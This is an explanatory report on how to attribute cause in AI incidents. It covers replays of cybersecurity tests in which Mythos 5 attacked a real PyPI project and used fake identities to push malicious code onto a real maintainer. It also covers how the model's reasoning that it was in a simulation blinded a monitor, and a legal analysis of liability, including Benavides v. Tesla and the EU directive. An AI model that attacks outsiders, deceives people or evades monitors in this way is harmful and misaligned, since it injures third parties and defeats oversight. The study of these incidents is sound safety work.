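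Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence, namely statements that access was forbidden. It had already recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company had agreed to take part. It engaged with the company's site in 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing a long-established business. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

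### A lucky stop

The research model had seemed to behave best because it stopped by itself. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, for up to ten actions at a time.

| What Anthropic changed | Replays in which the model stood down |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Began the model's reasoning with a neutral sentence | 14% |
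| Began it with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Began it with a statement that the company was real | 100% |

The real company's name made a difference, since no replay stopped without it, but stopping at that point was unlikely even with the name. The neutral sentence is a placebo, like the one in Canale and Soulis's experiments. Adding any words to the model's reasoning may raise the rate somewhat, so the fair comparison for the last row is 14% rather than 5.5%, and the effect is still very large.

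How worrying the 5.5% is depends on whether the model's successive decisions are independent. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 400 about 90% of the time. If a model that continues once tends to continue every time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

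In another edit, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every replay that started when the model found its target gone abandoned the task within four turns, but only 40% of those that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, did so within ten. A working exit would therefore probably have prevented both this attack and the one by the Opus 4.6 version, and adding one is much cheaper than retraining a model.

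### Putting another model in its place

Anthropic also handed the transcripts to newer models just before the harmful actions and sampled one turn.

| Transcript | Original model did not proceed | Opus 5 did not proceed | Mythos 5.1 did not proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | About 0% | About 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | About 48% | 82% |

At that step of the PyPI incident, the choice of model made a large difference. On the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 did no better than the model it replaced, so a single incident is not enough to rank models. All these figures come from models that were given another model's history and one turn to respond, so a model that declined might have proceeded a few turns later.

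The rates also depend on what the grader counts. Mythos 5 proceeded in about 77% of these replays, but in the certificate experiment it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays from the same action. The experiments used different measures over different numbers of turns, so comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than the percentages. Anthropic gives similar advice about its graders.

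One experiment reran part of a model's training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without certain tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, which staff had found more usable. For the assessment, Anthropic returned to a checkpoint partway through training and resumed with a broader set of these tasks. It then scored biased reasoning (explaining away inconvenient evidence) from 1 to 10 in simulated exercises. The retrained model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

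This is counterfactual replay applied to a developer's decision, and few outsiders could do it. It supports the general claim that the omission made biased reasoning worse. It doesn't show that, with the extra training, Mythos 5 would have left PyPI alone, because Anthropic didn't report running the retrained version through the incident.

### Replaying the safeguards

Anthropic also took the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5, a model for general release, and ran them on the transcripts of the three incidents it studied in depth. These safeguards had been absent during the incidents. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, but this is less informative than it seems, because they were probably reacting to the instructions for a hacking exercise, which would not have taken place with them on. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still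 flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and a single flag ends a session.

A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

In the overdose, the pharmacist's failure to check and the disabled alarm were separate faults, but here the same faulty reasoning accompanied the attack and made the monitor ineffective. An investigator who treated the monitor as an independent backup would overestimate how much protection it offered.

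### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as intended.) It argued that the models had received false information about the internet and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was simulated. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment withdrew the July claims about what the models believed, because the only evidence for them was what the models wrote.

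Several findings undermined those claims. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the PyPI incident, one at a time and without the preceding history. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real only about 1% of the time. So the model could recognise real evidence when it was shown in isolation, but rarely did so during the task.

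Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge that it might be causing real harm when it was told that no operator would read its reply. Asked partway through, it acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers with that assurance and 13% without it. Tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity gave weak signs of doubt that the model had not expressed. Anthropic calls those results inconclusive on their own, partly because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

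The main reason for optimism in the July account was that the research model had stopped. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but noted that only the newest model had stopped unprompted. The 5.5% figure shows that this one good outcome revealed little about the model.

The revision seems right about the models, and it doesn't change the earlier point about the misconfiguration, since Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause. The July account could not support the phrase "closer to", which ranks one but-for cause above another. The resampling can't justify that ranking either, because it shows only that a faulty setup does not excuse the model.

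### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag challenge by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

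AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

Some prompts also contained errors that seemed to rule out every legitimate solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried a prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with such prompts. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with sound instructions, so the errors can't explain all of it.

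The original runs can be compared without any replay. All 122 had open internet access, yet 112 stayed within bounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the remaining five models did so in none of their 44.

These runs involved the real internet, so doubts about simulation don't apply to them, but they weren't fully independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. One bad run could therefore make another more likely, so the count of nine may overstate how many times Mythos 5 would have gone wrong if the runs had been independent.

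### Editing the model's memory

A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once. The software therefore has the model summarise its work from time to time and carry on from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used this step to replay AISI's worst case:

1. They produced a summary of the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
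2. They added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model resume from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of its tools.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the maintainer was real and in scope.

This method improves on inserting a sudden clue because the new fact appears to the model as something it has already learned. Investigators can also add facts one at a time and watch the model's answers and actions separately.

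With about four added facts, Mythos 5 classified the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person more than half the time, but with all 16 facts, it still attacked in every replay. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Those three attacks are alarming, but the other 22 replays show that the prohibition made a large difference. The attack followed every time without the prohibition, so Tian and Pearl's lower and upper bounds on the probability of necessity are both (1 − 0.12) / 1, or 0.88. This estimate is rough because, with 25 replays, the true attack rate under the prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

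The replay also doesn't show what a prohibition alone would have done in July, because it compared a summary with 16 added facts to one with the same 16 facts and a prohibition. An instruction in the original prompt might affect the model more than a line in a summary. The edited summary also contained contradictory statements, and the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned the contradictions before it attacked.

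Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions in five of the six other models whose replays they reported. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When they asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

They also examined how the models justified calling the maintainer simulated. A common argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 used them most, more than some less capable models did. This is good evidence that the errors came from a bias towards finishing the task rather than a lack of ability.

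### Eight models in 100 scenarios

Replaying one incident can't show whether its circumstances were a fluke, so Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges in which a model could attack an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public project. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
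|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros at the bottom probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack wouldn't work, so it might attempt one if there were fewer obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be out of bounds.

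Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in these scenarios, but both often continued one that Mythos 5 had begun. The history they inherited from Mythos 5 may explain much of the difference, as the fading effect of Anthropic's reminder would suggest. If so, replays that start just before the harmful act overstate how often a newer model would have reached that act on its own.

A percentage from one test doesn't hold in another, either. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but Anthropic counted more kinds of action and used an automated tester that pushed the models toward them. Both sets of results still put Mythos 5 well ahead of the others.

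### Setup and model as joint causes

The evidence on each factor is uneven, but it points the same way in the two cases involving Mythos 5.

| Change | PyPI incident | AISI incident |
|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | No real system within reach | No real person within reach |
| A different model | Opus 5 declined the next step in every replay | Opus 5.5 attacked in no replay |
| An explicit limit | A fresh reminder stopped 90% of replays; one three turns old stopped 40% | A prohibition stopped 22 of 25 replays that already included 16 added facts |
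| Developer's safeguards on | The classifiers would have ended the session | No published replay |

The connection was certainly a but-for cause of both attacks, and the model very probably was too. "The test was misconfigured" and "the model behaved badly" are therefore compatible, just as "user error" and "the AI did it" were in Amazon's outage. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise treats alignment as a contributing cause alongside the security of the test.

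The outcome has to be defined first because the maintainer's causal role depends on it. The maintainer's refusal helped prevent malicious code from entering the project, but it came too late to affect whether an agent tried to deceive a real person. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent's attempt from succeeding.

### When the model recognises a test

The most important fact in both incidents was that the targets were real. Investigators cannot responsibly reproduce that condition, because a second attack on real people would be another incident, so every replay was a simulation. A model that called its surroundings simulated during a replay was therefore correct, although the same statement had been false in July.

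This can bias the results in either direction. A model may attack more freely if it treats its targets as fake, which inflates the attack rate, or behave better if it treats the situation as a possible test of its own conduct, which lowers the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both interpretations in the models' reasoning.

In 89% of the 100-scenario runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' results were fabricated. The incident replays excluded it for that reason, and its 32% figure may not be a fair estimate of what it would do on the real internet. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the same in 24% of runs, and the other models did so in under 10%.

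Suspicion of an alignment test appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer Claude models, which attacked least. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether those models have become better behaved or just better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum, comparing the two organisations' October reports, notes that Anthropic is more inclined to credit training for the fewer attacks. The retraining experiment only partly supports Anthropic's view, because it also measured behaviour in simulated exercises.

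Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 wrongly said it was in a simulation in two incidents. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may have caused it. The investigator could also compare how often the model mentions simulation in the original log and in unedited replays. A large difference would suggest that the replay had changed the thing under investigation.

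Other weaknesses are easier to repair. Most of the replays began late in a run, so earlier misbehaviour was already in the model's history and may have encouraged more. Longer replays from earlier starting points would help. Simulated tools can also return results that real ones wouldn't. AI graders classified most of the replay results, and Anthropic's staff could check only some of them, so more human checking would help too.

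The published findings also come from interested parties, since Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and AISI ran the test that let it loose. Both have turned to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. AISI was still arranging METR's access to its own transcripts when it published in October. Neither Anthropic's account nor AISI's includes any findings from METR.

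## How do courts and regulators decide when the evidence is incomplete?

A court has to decide for one side even when the evidence is incomplete, whereas Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could publish their findings with some questions still open. If a log is missing or nobody can re-run the incident, the court needs rules on how probable a cause must be and on who loses when neither side can prove its case.

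### Factual cause and legal cause

In a US claim over negligence or a defective product, the claimant has to prove both factual cause and legal cause. Proving factual cause usually means showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's negligence or the defect (the but-for test). The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US law that many courts follow, makes an exception for multiple sufficient causes. If either of two acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, both are factual causes.

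In the two-dose case, the exception makes each order a cause, as the NESS test does. Under Halpern's modified definition, each order is only part of a cause, but a court would be unlikely to excuse the vendor for that reason. The exception gives no basis for blaming the clinician in the blocked-order case, because that order never reached the child.

The Restatement also covers three people who lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, when any two would have been enough. It counts all three as factual causes, although no one person's push was necessary or sufficient. The modified definition gives nearly the same answer, because each pair is a cause and each person is therefore part of a cause.

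Courts then use legal cause, or proximate cause, to exclude some of the factual causes. Under the Restatement, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. This limit matters most when someone else's later act, called an intervening act, also contributes to the harm. The vendor might argue that the pharmacist's approval was such an act, but a court would probably reject the argument because hurried approval is one of the main reasons a bad draft is dangerous. The vendor would have a much better defence if a nurse had deliberately used the draft to poison the child.

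The equations could be identical in both stories, as in Halpern's example of the petrol and the cigarette. Legal cause is mainly a judgment about how far liability should extend.

### More likely than not

The usual standard of proof in a US civil case is "more likely than not", a probability above one half. For factual cause, that roughly means a probability of necessity above 0.5. In the replays of the prescription, that probability was between 0.625 and 0.875, so the family would meet the standard even at the lower bound.

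In general, the lower limit exceeds one half only if harm is more than twice as common with the suspected cause as without it. Some US courts apply the same rule of thumb to epidemiological evidence about toxic substances. If the overdose rate without the instruction not to ask questions had been 50% rather than 30%, the limits would have been 0.375 and 0.625. The replays alone could not then have settled the case, and the family would have needed other evidence, such as the log entry about the growth chart.

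The standard is also all-or-nothing. Suppose pharmacists at this hospital catch four in ten wrong weights when errors are planted as a test. The chance that a check would have saved the child is then about 40%, so a claim based on the skipped check fails. If 100 children suffered overdoses this way, none of their families could recover damages, although checks would have prevented about 40 of the overdoses. Some US states let patients recover damages in proportion to the chance they lost through a doctor's negligence. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that approach in 1984.

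Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to the defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose pellet had hit him in the eye. The probability was about one half for each hunter, which was not enough to prove that either had caused the injury. California's Supreme Court made each of them prove that the pellet wasn't his, and neither could. Only one hunter had hit the eye, so the problem was missing evidence rather than overdetermination. The same problem would arise if a hospital used two AI tools and its log didn't show which had drafted a harmful order.

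### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), McGee bent down for his phone and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that the couple were standing next to the Tahoe.

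McGee's inattention was plainly a but-for cause, and the trial was about the car's role. The plaintiffs argued that the software should have warned McGee and braked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla found partially responsible for fatal crash involving Autopilot* (2025). Tesla replied that McGee was solely to blame, that his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot, and that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. In that last point, Tesla compared the car with others on sale, whereas the plaintiffs compared it with a safer design.

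Vehicle data from the seconds before the crash could show what the software had detected, and so whether it had time to warn the driver. Tesla repeatedly denied having some of this evidence, but a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it. Tesla then said it had made an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Such data can help the manufacturer too. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

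In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) gives the damages:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for all the harm | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla | About $243 million |

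McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require him to pay his 67%.

These percentages express comparative fault, a judgment about both how badly each party behaved and what each contributed, so the verdict is not evidence that Autopilot caused a third of the crash. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and the software's failure, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2, and neither measure gives 33%. Another jury could accept the same causal facts and choose 20% or 50%.

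The punitive damages reflect causation even less. Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains that the judge told the jury to consider how much Tesla knew of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its financial resources.

The two sides also disagreed about a pre-trial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla applied the cap to its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The plaintiffs applied it to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would leave the $200 million punitive award well below the cap.

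The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to void the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. According to 快科技, they mainly argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court ignored a cap in Florida law. Neither argument concerns what caused the crash.

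Tesla has settled several similar cases, including one in September over a car on Autopilot that hit a fire engine in 2023. The terms are confidential, so the case will produce no finding on what the software contributed to the crash.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union handles missing evidence differently. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were negligent. "Product" now includes software, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a company that lost money in an outage like Amazon's could not use the directive.

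A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the explanatory recitals, the European Parliament and Council extend this to foreseeable misuse, such as when a machine user loses concentration. They add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. So the pharmacist's inattention or the model's unpredictability isn't enough to show that the vendor's product was safe. But the release of a newer version that queries the weight doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

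A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to compile existing evidence into an understandable form. This power would cover an annotated log of the child's prescription, but probably not 200 new replays. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so if the family sues only the vendor, it must rely on national law to get the hospital's records.

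The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 provides several presumptions.

| If this is true | The court presumes | In the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The vendor withholds the system prompt |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | The tool lacks a logging function that the law requires |
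| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | Unlikely to apply: the tool multiplied correctly |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | A causal link | Accepting impossible weights typically leads to wrong doses |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | The family would have to explain the model's inner workings |

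The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. It could defeat the presumption of a causal link, for example, if the vendor's log showed that the child would have received the same overdose from a tool without the defect.

The directive doesn't define "likely". Its recitals say that national courts often demand a high degree of probability, and that this presumption requires less. A judge who would normally want near certainty could therefore presume the link from the replay evidence, with its lower limit of 0.625.

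The presumption in Article 10's first row covers only the defect, so a missing log does not automatically establish causation. It is less clear whether a court can presume the causal link from a presumed defect, because the directive requires that the defect be "established". Poland's draft law would allow this, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

The directive departs from *Benavides* on shared responsibility. A third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although the injured person's own fault may. Under such a rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation and would have had to recover McGee's share from him under national law. In the overdose, the vendor could owe the child full compensation despite the pharmacist's approval and the disabled alarm. Shapley values might help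 the vendor and the hospital divide the cost afterwards, but they would not reduce what the family receives.

Even when the causal link is clear, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

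### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. By early December, at least five had done so:

- Hungary, in December 2025.
- Croatia and Lithuania, in June 2026.
- Slovakia, later in 2026.
- Germany, whose parliament passed its law in October, as Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports.

Wolf Theiss found in late November that Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had only drafts or bills. In late summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

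If a country misses the deadline, a family generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private vendor. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the family may be able to sue the state for its delay.

The national versions also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. If the vendor sold its prescribing tool before then, the old rules from 1985 apply, unless a later update changed the tool so substantially that it counts as a new product.

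### The proposal that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the *EU AI Liability Directive*, in 2022 because it is hard to prove that a person's fault led to harm when an AI system stands between the two. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The proposed presumption covered only the causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output. Suppose the hospital was at fault for telling the model not to ask clinicians questions. The court could have presumed that this instruction influenced the model's output if that was reasonably likely, but the family would still have had to prove that the output led to the overdose.

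The Product Liability Directive doesn't fully replace this, because it covers manufacturers and suppliers but not organisations that only use a product. A family that blames the hospital's use of the tool has to rely on ordinary national law and its usual burden of proof.

### Reporting an incident before the cause is known

Regulators often have to act before anyone has established the cause. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected link is enough to trigger the duty. For serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days.

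An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. "Indirectly" matters because a person often acts on an AI system's output before any harm occurs. The Commission's 2025 draft guidance gives the example of a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. So a provider can't avoid reporting just because a human made the final decision. Reporting an incident doesn't establish that the AI was at fault, or even that it was an actual cause.

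After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule suits counterfactual replay, since the provider can test a copy and leave the original alone. But the provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, and because the rule refers to investigations, it may not cover a routine update that overwrites the model. Such an update could destroy the same evidence, so authorities should ask for a preserved copy at once.

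The duty covers only high-risk systems, so, like the logging duties, it probably won't apply in practice until the postponed rules on those systems take effect. If the prescribing tool is a medical device, the overdose falls mainly under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has similar rules on causal links and on altering the device.

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, regardless of cause, if a driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The rule includes crashes in which the software played no part, but it prevents manufacturers from delaying a report by disputing the cause.

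### Are presumptions fair?

The best argument for presumptions is that the vendor usually controls the evidence. Chambers' *Defective by design* notes that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do. Without a presumption, a vendor can benefit from keeping poor logs, because a victim's family can't prove its case. A presumption removes that advantage and makes a complete log the vendor's best defence. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* found the data missing from their case only because they could hire a forensic expert, which many families couldn't do.

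US courts have other remedies, but these can be harder to obtain. If a party to a federal case loses electronic evidence that can't be replaced, the judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable, but only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. The EU directive doesn't mention intent.

Florida law, like European law, uses presumptions. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded, and kept the state's presumption of a product defect. In November, another Florida panel ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist because the judge had told jurors they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist disproved it, according to Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*. Florida courts are evidently more willing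 to presume that a product was defective than that a driver was careless.

The strongest objection is that a vendor can be made to pay for harm that nobody has shown it caused. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the tool was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the overdose. Each is likely, so a court could presume both, but the chance that both are true is only 36%. The same problem arises without presumptions when US juries decide each element of a claim separately, but a lower standard of proof makes it worse.

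Businesses also complain that the rules are vague. Freshfields' *Product risks today* points out that the directive doesn't explain what counts as failing to disclose evidence. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* asks whether a technical breach alone would be enough. A vendor that erased the child's prompt on schedule to protect privacy might face the same presumption as one that hid it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on Article 10.

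Presumptions seem fairest when the vendor could have kept the evidence and didn't. They are harder to defend when the vendor disclosed everything and even its engineers can't explain the output. In that case, the court is deciding who should bear the loss rather than what caused the overdose. Making the vendor bear it is reasonable, since a vendor can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers.

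The directive requires the Commission to set up a public database of appeal judgments. Anyone using it to study how AI systems cause harm should count cases where a court presumed the causal link separately from cases where the claimant proved it.
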